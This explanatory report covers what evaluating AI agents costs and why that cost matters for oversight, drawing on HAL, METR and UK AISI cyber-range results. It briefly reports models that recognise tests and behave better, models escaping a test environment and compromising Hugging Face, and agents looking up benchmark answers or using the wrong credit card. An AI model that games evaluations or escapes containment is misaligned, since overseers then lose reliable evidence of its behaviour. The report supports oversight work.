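# Evaluation cost and the oversight of AI systems

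## What evaluations cost and what overseers use them for

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test or review of what the system can do or how it behaves. Companies evaluate the models they build. Governments, nonprofits and academic researchers also evaluate them to judge whether a system is safe to release, buy or leave running. When most AI systems only answered questions, evaluating them usually cost little compared with building them. Agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, can cost more to evaluate. An agent may work on a single test task for hours or even days, which means paying for a rented machine and for all the text the agent reads and writes.

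### Before release, in use and after an incident

Companies test a model before releasing it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading developers have committed to choosing a model's safeguards according to its measured abilities, so a bad measurement can lead to the wrong safeguards. Governments also test models, and by mid-2026 eleven jurisdictions had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Outsiders need no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, though they usually start after its release. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI,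 records that CAISI assessed one such model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. The nonprofit METR measures how long a task an agent can finish on its own. Academics run public comparisons such as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where one round of tests cost about $40,000.

Monitoring is the continuous checking of a system's inputs, outputs or actions while it is in use. The main argument for it is that tests before release take place under controlled conditions, and people then use the system in ways that nobody tried. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make this argument on CAISI's behalf in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They add that a model may respond differently to the same input, and that some models have detected that they were being tested (usually called evaluation awareness), which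 raises the suspicion that they act differently elsewhere. Monitoring falls mostly to the company that runs the model and the businesses that build products on it, because they hold the records. But a developer often does not know what its customers do with a model unless they report it, and privacy law or a contract may forbid either side to show activity logs to an outsider.

After an incident, investigators work out what happened from transcripts, which record an agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. Here too the company usually has the transcripts, so outside investigators depend on the company for access. The practice is still new. Participants in the CAISI workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria. In one prominent case, OpenAI models escaped their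 test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* connects the episode with renewed calls for realistic testing.

### The running cost

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, gives names to the parts of an evaluation. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a defined measure of success. A run (Anthropic's word is "trial") is one attempt by an agent at one task. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and decides how it works through the task, so anyone who tests an agent tests a model and a scaffold together. To these one has to add the token, a word or part of a word, which is the unit by which companies measure and price the use of their models. The cost of putting one agent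 through a set of tasks is then

cost = tasks × repeats × (tokens × price per token + computing for the test environment + grading)

where everything inside the brackets is the amount for one run.

MLE-bench is a set of 75 machine-learning competitions that OpenAI turned into tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, calculates the cost of running it. Each attempt at a competition uses a graphics processor for 24 hours at $1.50 an hour, so attempting all 75 once costs $2,700 in computing. Tokens for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, bring the total to roughly $5,500, or about $73 per competition. Running the full set three times with each of six models would cost close to $100,000, before grading.

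An evaluation's token cost depends a good deal on how carefully its scaffold is built. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. In preliminary trials, they made a small change to the scaffold so that it reused text the model had already processed. This cut the tested model's token costs about fivefold without changing its measured performance. So the published price of an evaluation may reflect the engineering as much as the difficulty of the test.

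Grading costs vary even more. A program that checks whether an agent's code works is fast and cheap, but Anthropic warns that such programs can reject valid answers that nobody foresaw. Human experts provide the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive. A model judge, an AI model that grades the work or behavior of another, falls between the two. It can handle open-ended answers, but it costs more than a simple program and needs to be calibrated against human graders before its grades can be trusted. Whether the cost of grading open-ended work can fall far depends on how good these judges are and how much human checking they still need.

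### Costs that come before the first run

The formula leaves out what an evaluator spends to set up a test. Someone has to write the tasks and make sure that an agent cannot pass them by cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each of their eight tasks. An evaluator who works with an unreleased model also needs secure access to it and staff who can interpret the results. Such staff can be very scarce. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that the US Treasury, with more than 100,000 employees, had fewer than five full-time people dedicated to evaluation of any kind.

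Measuring human performance for comparison can cost more than all the agent's runs. An agent's score on a research task means little without knowing how a skilled person would do with the same time and equipment. METR's RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours. At $119 an hour, the salary rate in Jaffe and Sherburn's accounts, up to 568 hours of work would cost nearly $68,000, though METR's experts may have earned more or less. On the article's figures, the computing for one agent's pass through the seven tasks costs between $140 and $840.

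The gap is wider in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, whose attempts cost an average of $9,123 each, compared with $282 a run for the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5. If every expert made one attempt, their attempts cost about $219,000 in total. Opus 5.5 made six runs at each of the seven tasks it did not refuse, which cost about $12,000. Spread across the study's 20 models, the expert attempts cost only about $11,000 per model, but an evaluator testing a single model would have to pay the full amount.

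Tests of AI agents rarely include a human comparison, as *AppSci-Bench* (2026) notes. That benchmark, in which AI models build agents of their own, includes a modest one. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours and permission to use an AI coding assistant. This is much better than no comparison, but two attempts are too few to show how widely competent people differ on a task, and results from people who could use an AI assistant don't measure unaided human skill.

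Fixed costs also recur. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to rate the length of their tasks. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so evaluators pay for many hours that yield no completion time. About a year later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the strongest models were solving too many of them for the test to tell those models apart. METR's remedy is to build much longer tasks, which will also take people longer to complete.

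### Why precision is expensive

If an agent succeeds at 20 of 50 tasks, its measured success rate is 40%. When the tasks are a random sample of the work the evaluator cares about, the standard error of that rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators report both the standard error and the confidence interval. Here the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 0.069, and the margin is about ±14 percentage points, so the agent's true rate could plausibly be 27% or 53%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the margin would take four times as many tasks, or 200.

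Those 200 runs must be on 200 different tasks. Miller separates the luck of which tasks are in the test from the luck of how the model does on each one, and repeating the same tasks reduces only the second. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, running each task four times instead of once halves the variance, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For a 50-task test, four runs per task would shrink the margin of error from ±14 points to about ±10, and further runs could never bring it below ±8. An evaluator who wants ±7 must build 150 new tasks as well as pay for more runs. At TasteVal's 30 hours per task, building them would add 4,500 hours of work to the evaluation's fixed costs.

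Similar tasks add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after correcting for questions that shared a passage. Comparisons between two models are less precise than scores for one. If both models succeed about 40% of the time and each is tested on a different set of 50 tasks, the margin on the difference between them is about ±19 points. Giving both the same tasks helps, because models tend to fail at the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the margin returns to about ±14 points. With margins this wide, an overseer could easily miss a real rise in a dangerous ability from one version to the next.

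Evaluators run each task several times because an agent's results vary from run to run, and reliability is often what they want to measure. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds three times out of four will complete three runs in a row only 42% of the time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, as having 89 tasks with five runs each, which makes 445 runs for every agent.

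Showing that a failure is rare can take a very large number of test runs. An overseer may want assurance that an agent almost never does something disastrous, such as deleting a customer's records. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level. For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one of the runs fails, the number needed rises to roughly 47,000.

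If each run cost $2, 30,000 runs would cost $60,000, which a university group might conceivably raise. At $100 a run, they would cost $3 million, and at $282, the cost per run of TasteVal's best model, about $8.5 million. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not a strict standard for a popular product, since an agent that carries out a million tasks a day could meet it and still fail 100 times daily.

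The 3/n rule also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. METR doubts this, stating in its progress report that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and do behave better then. If so, 30,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate in tests but not in use, however much the evaluator spends.

### Money or something else

People disagree about whether the expense of evaluation limits how well anyone can monitor and govern AI, and whether cheaper automated evaluation would change that. Rao and colleagues heard about several kinds of obstacles from the people who do the work: financial costs, a shortage of qualified staff, missing standards, poor visibility into the systems, and competitive pressure. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that money is the main constraint, because academics, government institutes and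 journalists now run out of budget before they meet a technical obstacle. The opposite view is that access, independence, legal authority and immature science matter more. Ho and colleagues count funding as a central problem too, but they also describe a law school whose license for an AI product prohibited any "test or review" of it until the school negotiated the clause away.

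## Testing AI agents in public on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A team at Princeton University runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which lists the cost of each test next to the agent's score. The team works outside the AI companies, so its spending gives a fair idea of what an outside evaluator can afford.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Their software accepts almost any agent, spreads its runs over hundreds of rented machines and records every model call and its price. Running a benchmark one task at a time could take weeks, and the software cut this to hours. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 each. Their transcripts contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. Each combination of model and scaffold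 attempted each task only once.

The team also used AI models to read 1,634 of the transcripts, and found eight cases in which an agent had looked up a benchmark's answers online and others in which an agent booked a flight with the wrong credit card. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which shows how often the flags were right but not how many problems the models missed. In a separate check, the team discovered that one customer-service scaffold contained examples from the test, and discarded its results after having paid for the runs.

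### Why one benchmark can cost $5 or $2,829

GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. HAL uses 165 of them, and the most expensive run cost $2,829. The prices below come from Princeton University's *HAL* website and two of its subpages, *GAIA Benchmark* and *o3 Medium (April 2025)*.

| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Score | Price of one pass |
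|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | o3 | HAL Generalist | 28% | $2,829 |
| GAIA | o3 | Open Deep Research | 33% | $136 |
| GAIA | DeepSeek V3 | HAL Generalist | 36% | $5 |
| GAIA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL Generalist | 75% | $178 |
| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4 | Browser-Use | 40% | $1,577 |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5 | SeeAct | 42% | $171 |
| Online Mind2Web | o3 | Browser-Use | 29% | $372 |
| Online Mind2Web | o3 | SeeAct | 39% | $259 |

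On GAIA, OpenAI's o3 cost 21 times as much to run in one scaffold as in the other, and it scored lower in the more expensive one. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, scored higher than o3 did in either scaffold, and its run cost $5.

Kapoor and colleagues use Online Mind2Web, a test of 300 tasks on real websites, to show how much the scaffold matters. Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in another and scored two points lower. With o3 in both scaffolds, the cost differs by a factor of only 1.4, so the scaffold alone probably doesn't explain most of the ninefold gap. The two-point difference also means little, since each score has a margin of error of between five and six points.

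Prices per token explain part of the spread. When the HAL team ran its tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The rest comes from the number of tokens, which depends heavily on the scaffold. A model retains nothing between calls, so a simple scaffold resends the whole record of the run at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens in a run of 10 steps and about 10 million in a run of 100 steps. The longer run has ten times the steps but costs about 90 times as much, unless the provider discounts text the model has already processed.

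The token budget then determines how long an agent that is making no progress can continue. At o3's listed prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, a $2,829 bill corresponds to at least 350 million tokens, or more than two million per question.

Higher spending often did not improve scores. Kapoor and colleagues compared models using little or no extra reasoning with the same models using a lot of it, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the extra reasoning did not raise the score. Larger budgets help much more on some cyber tests, though. The most expensive model achieved a score that no cheaper option could match on only one of the nine benchmarks.

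The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. They tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

### How question-and-answer tests became cheap

Evaluation was already expensive before agents arrived, but evaluators had mostly solved the problem. In 2022, researchers at Stanford released HELM, which tested 30 language models on 42 sets of questions and similar short tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the total at roughly $100,000, with fees of up to $10,926 for a single model. Perlitz and colleagues then found that they could get nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, gives every model a small test first and reserves detailed testing for the models near the top.

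Another project, tinyBenchmarks, reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated the full score to within about 2%. It relied on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the theory gives each question a difficulty b and each model an ability θ, and assumes that

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. Evaluators work out each question's difficulty from the results of models that have taken the whole test. A new model then answers only the 100 chosen questions, which is enough to estimate its ability. The formula uses that estimate to predict how the model would do on the other 13,900.

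The theory also shows which questions are most informative. If p is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, the information in its answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. A question that the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly gives less than a fifth as much information.

*Anchor Points* (2023) similarly uses the results of known models to pick a small set of questions that can represent the whole benchmark. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, 1 to 30 questions were enough to rank 87 combinations of model and prompt.

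### Why agent tests shrink less

Franck Ndzomga applied the same idea to agents in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. The paper's mid-difficulty filter keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. It removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. If price is proportional to the number of tasks, that makes a test 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. (*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* rounds this to between 2 and 3.5.) One pass through each of six HAL benchmarks costs about $720 in total for an agent of median price, and the filter would save about $447 of that.

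Agent benchmarks have too few tasks for hundredfold savings. HAL's version of SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, has 50 tasks. The filter leaves 21, and a hundredfold cut would leave less than one. One task also can't substitute for many others, because agents' results on different tasks are only weakly correlated. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across the eight benchmarks.

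Evaluators can hardly reduce the size of some tests. For The Well, a collection of physics simulations and other scientific data, they must train each candidate model from scratch many times. Testing one new design takes about 960 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about $2,400, and nobody has a general method for reducing this cost.

### Ranking known agents and measuring a new model

A shortened benchmark may rank agents correctly and still get their scores wrong. Ndzomga checked both rankings and scores, for instance by choosing tasks based on the results of some scaffolds and then testing agents built on another. The best selection method for each benchmark still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predicted scores held up much less well, accounting for 90% of the variation in true scores under the easiest conditions but only 65% with an unfamiliar scaffold and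 54% when the method had to predict a random fifth of the agents at once. Ndzomga therefore advises people who use a shortened benchmark to report rankings rather than raw scores.

That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but a company or regulator that ties safeguards to a level of ability needs the score itself, most of all for a model stronger than any before it. The mid-difficulty filter discards the tasks that nearly all earlier agents failed, which are the ones where a much stronger agent would show new abilities. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability can make the chosen tasks obsolete and recommends a full run when this happens. A new benchmark also needs full runs by five to ten different agents before the filter works, and closer to fifteen before it is stable.

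*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines the problem of stronger models. It compares 11 methods of predicting a model's full score from a few questions, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. Every method received the complete results of some models but only 50 answers from each new one. The simplest method averages the scores of 50 randomly chosen answers. When the new models resembled the old ones, this method missed the true score by 4.8 percentage points on average, and the best method missed by 2.7.

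The researchers then gave the methods data from only the weaker half of the models and had them predict the scores of the top 30%. The random sample did about as well as before, with an average error of 4.6 points. The error of the previously best method rose to 12.8 points. Two methods from tinyBenchmarks had smaller errors of 4.7 and 5.1 points, but neither beat the random sample.

Only one method beat picking tasks at random, with an error of 4.0 points. It predicts each answer from the results of known models, then corrects the total using its prediction errors on the 50 answers it has. Zhang and colleagues studied tests that models answer directly, without tools. Agents are unlikely to be easier to predict, because their scores depend so much on the scaffold. An overseer testing an unusually strong new model on a small budget would do better to pick tasks at random than to use most of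 the more sophisticated methods.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores across 133 benchmarks and estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different predictors disagree. An evaluator could use these estimates to decide which tests to run in full, but disagreement can't reveal an error that all the predictors share.

### What reliability costs

HAL's $40,000 paid for one attempt at each task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates that eight attempts at each would cost about $320,000. The article illustrates the need for repeated attempts with τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. One agent's success rate on it fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

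If that agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would complete eight in a row less than 2% of the time. It managed 25%, so it handled some tasks dependably and others erratically. An evaluator who only wants to know which tasks an agent completes every time can run fewer attempts by stopping at the first failure on each task. With these success rates, that would take between 3.1 and 5.2 attempts per task on average instead of eight. But the evaluator would no longer learn how often the agent fails on tasks it doesn't complete every time.

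Members of the HAL team have since moved from measuring accuracy to measuring reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Those attempts alone came to 14,325 runs, two-thirds as many as in the original HAL study, which used nine benchmarks instead of two. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail on purpose.

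The researchers score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Four successes in five attempts give only 0.36. Over two years of new models, overall reliability improved modestly on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The tests covered only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so they are limited evidence about agents in general.

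The newest models show a similar gap on much simpler questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The main score is the chance that sixteen answers, four to each variant in a group, are all correct. A single wrong answer among the six cuts the score for that question from 1 to 1/3.

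The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which required all six answers to a question to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times, which one attempt would have exposed. The other half came from questions that a model failed some of the six times, which only repeated attempts could reveal.

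These results overstate how often models fail at ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong when they were designing the test. Individual people who tried one question from each group were right 91% of the time.

Repetition was affordable here because the answers were short. The study collected 58,752 answers, 2.7 times the number of HAL runs. GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 tokens of reasoning per answer, compared with 115,000 tokens in an average HAL run. The same number of agent runs would have cost about $108,000 at HAL's average price.

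### Who can afford to check

In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the EvalEval Coalition, a group working on AI evaluation, argues from these prices that if only the leading AI companies can afford statistically reliable tests, those companies will end up checking themselves. Comparing six models with three attempts each on PaperBench, which tests whether AI can reproduce research papers, would cost over $150,000.

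Many tests are far cheaper than that. By Ndzomga's count, the median price of one pass ranges from $22 on HAL's customer-service benchmark to $276 on Online Mind2Web, and running an agent of median price through seven HAL benchmarks costs about $800. According to HAL's page *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, two passes through CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published results, cost $4.21 and $2.79 with that open model. However, it solved only about a tenth of the tasks.

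Cheap agents don't always do worse. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the two best agents tied at 9.2%, though one cost $111 to run and the other $1.74. The best score on GAIA cost $178, so the $2,829 that critics of evaluation costs often quote reflects one bad pairing of model and scaffold more than the price of a good result.

A university group can therefore afford an initial test of most agents. Cost becomes an obstacle when the group wants to put an expensive new model through a long test, or to repeat every task often enough to measure reliability. These tests matter most for judging whether a powerful agent is safe to leave running.

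HAL is limited by faulty tasks as well as by cost. The reliability study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* adds that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in their original form. Repeating a faulty task makes the score more precise but does not correct the fault. HAL also depends partly on the companies whose models it tests, since OpenAI and Google donate API credits, which give it free use of their models. The donations allow more testing, but they would give a company some leverage if it disliked the results.

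By mid-November 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 26,597 runs, but Princeton University had stopped adding new models. The reason given on the website is the move to reliability, with no mention of cost. The leaderboard's top entries still used models from 2025, so its results were about a year out of date for anyone looking for agents now on sale. A newer comparison, *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, also reports both quality and cost.

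HAL's team has declared CORE-Bench solved. Claude Opus 4.5, using a scaffold made by Anthropic, scored 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% after people checked the grades by hand. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the automatic grader had wrongly failed eight correct solutions. A bigger testing budget would have revealed these errors only if it also paid for human review.

The EvalEval authors' main remedy is to share detailed results so that organizations don't pay for the same test several times. A company, a university and an auditor may each run the same model on the same benchmark and publish only a final score, which nobody else can build on. Their coalition's project, Every Eval Ever, provides a common format for detailed results, tools that convert records from popular testing software, and a public site that stores them. The authors believe that using each expensive result twice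 would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined, but they give no calculation for this.

Ndzomga could study the mid-difficulty filter only because HAL and another leaderboard had published every agent's result on every task. HAL also releases its full transcripts, encrypted so that automated programs don't collect the answers and spoil the tests. But somebody still has to pay for the first test of each new model. If the model's developer pays, outsiders who reuse the results are relying on the developer's choice of scaffold, token budget and number of attempts.

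## Cyber tests at the UK AI Security Institute, where results depend on the budget

The token budget matters most when a test is meant to reveal a dangerous ability. An agent that runs out of tokens can get the same score as one that could never have done the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the British government, has measured this effect in its tests of hacking ability.

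### How the institute scores a model

A cyber range is a simulated computer network, usually modeled on a company's, that an AI agent can attack without harming anyone. AISI gives the agent a goal, a token limit and a machine with access to the network, then lets it work without human help.

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and counts how many the agent completes. This count shows progress long before any model finishes the attack, but the later steps take longer. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a run that completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. A human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and an estimated 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered about 43% of the work.

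AISI also has 71 narrower "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent proves it has succeeded by finding hidden text that a program can check.

### How results change with the budget

The table gives results on The Last Ones from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and from AISI's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
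|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Ten times as many tokens let Opus 4.6 complete about six more steps. This gain takes more money but no extra skill from whoever runs the agent. A better model helped more. Mythos Preview sometimes finished all 32 steps with 100 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 would need nearly 40 billion to average 32 steps, if every further tenfold increase also added six. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) puts the price of Opus 4.6's best run, at 100 million tokens, at about $80. At that rate, 40 billion tokens would cost over $30,000.

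AISI does not need separate runs for each budget. As McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explain, the evaluator lets every run continue to a high limit and records when it first succeeds. For any smaller budget t,

success rate at t = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs

Suppose four out of five runs succeed, after 2, 8, 20 and 45 million tokens. The success rate is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run, 40% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would report a quarter of the success rate at 50 million.

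All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of these tasks. Limiting the number of turns an agent may take has a similar effect. In results that AISI published alongside its own, the security company Irregular found that newer models kept improving as it allowed more turns, while older ones improved less.

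Larger token budgets don't help on every test. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from the usual 64,000 to 5 million, scores rose by an average of 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical test, scores barely changed between limits of 16,000 and 10 million tokens. AISI argues that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

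*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a test of offensive security skills, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a defensive test, more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher. If this pattern holds more widely, low-budget tests understate AI's usefulness to attackers more than its usefulness to defenders.

How much a typical published score understates a model's ability depends on the token budget treated as typical. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues started from the largest budgets in common use, which were 7.3 million tokens for one software benchmark and 16 million for another. Larger budgets added only 1.3 and 0.3 points respectively, so an evaluator already using the largest common budgets has little reason to pay for more on those two tests.

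The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI summarizes a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend is also steeper at the larger budget because newer models make better use of extra tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one. An overseer who relied on the smaller budget and measured a doubling time of 80 days would expect the horizon to become almost 5 times as long over 180 days, but at the larger budget, a doubling time of 45 days would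 make it 16 times as long.

### What a failure on a small budget shows

AISI compared the number of tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled person needs, using its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks. Token use rises roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, even when AISI counts only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. A task that takes a person eight times as long therefore needs about four to eight times as many tokens. The data vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

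A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model, including Mythos Preview, would have failed with a limit of 10 million. A test with a small budget can show that a model succeeds, but a failure shows only that the model failed at that budget.

To judge whether more tokens would have changed the result, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

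rate of gain = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope of a model's score curve is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and a slope below 1 is treated as a sign that the curve has flattened. A model that scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so 43% is only a lower bound on what it can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, but the model might still do better with another scaffold. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve flattened at a low score and Mythos Preview's at a high one, while the other three models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

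Too few attempts can mislead an evaluator in the same way. If Mythos Preview's true chance of finishing The Last Ones was 30%, three attempts would all fail 34% of the time. An evaluator would need nine attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Bowley notes that Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which suggests about $400 for a run of 100 million tokens and $3,600 for nine. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Each version had only ten attempts, so the difference between them could be luck.

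### Zero Energy, the hardest range

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for the agent to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find a way in when nobody has planted one. AISI told the agents only what to achieve.

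Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

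With a smaller token budget, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded far less often. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its median run used 73.1 million tokens. Under the 50 million limit that AISI applied to its narrower tasks, at least half of the twelve successes would have counted as failures. Under a 10 million limit there might have been none, since $50 buys about 22 million tokens at the median run's price. The significance of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also depends on how many tokens AISI allowed it.

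Several of the test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Security software was running on the network, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. In a real company, defenders would typically have had 15 hours or more to notice the intruder. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the outer ones, so AISI has not yet shown that these models can break into such a network from outside.

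Zorz lists other limitations. AISI had turned off one of Windows's security features for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest updates. The network was small and didn't use the cloud services that most organizations rely on. But AISI says that a larger budget, a better scaffold or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

At the median prices, the 23 successful runs cost about $6,700 in total, roughly a sixth of what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent on its main round of tests. A university group could probably afford that, but it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to run the same test. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and without its safeguards, and OpenAI decides who gets that kind of access.

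AISI also had little time, testing GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13. Twelve runs of median length would have taken nearly eight days one after another, so AISI probably ran several at once. An evaluator with enough money for tokens would still need the equipment and staff to manage parallel runs.

### The cost of replacing tests

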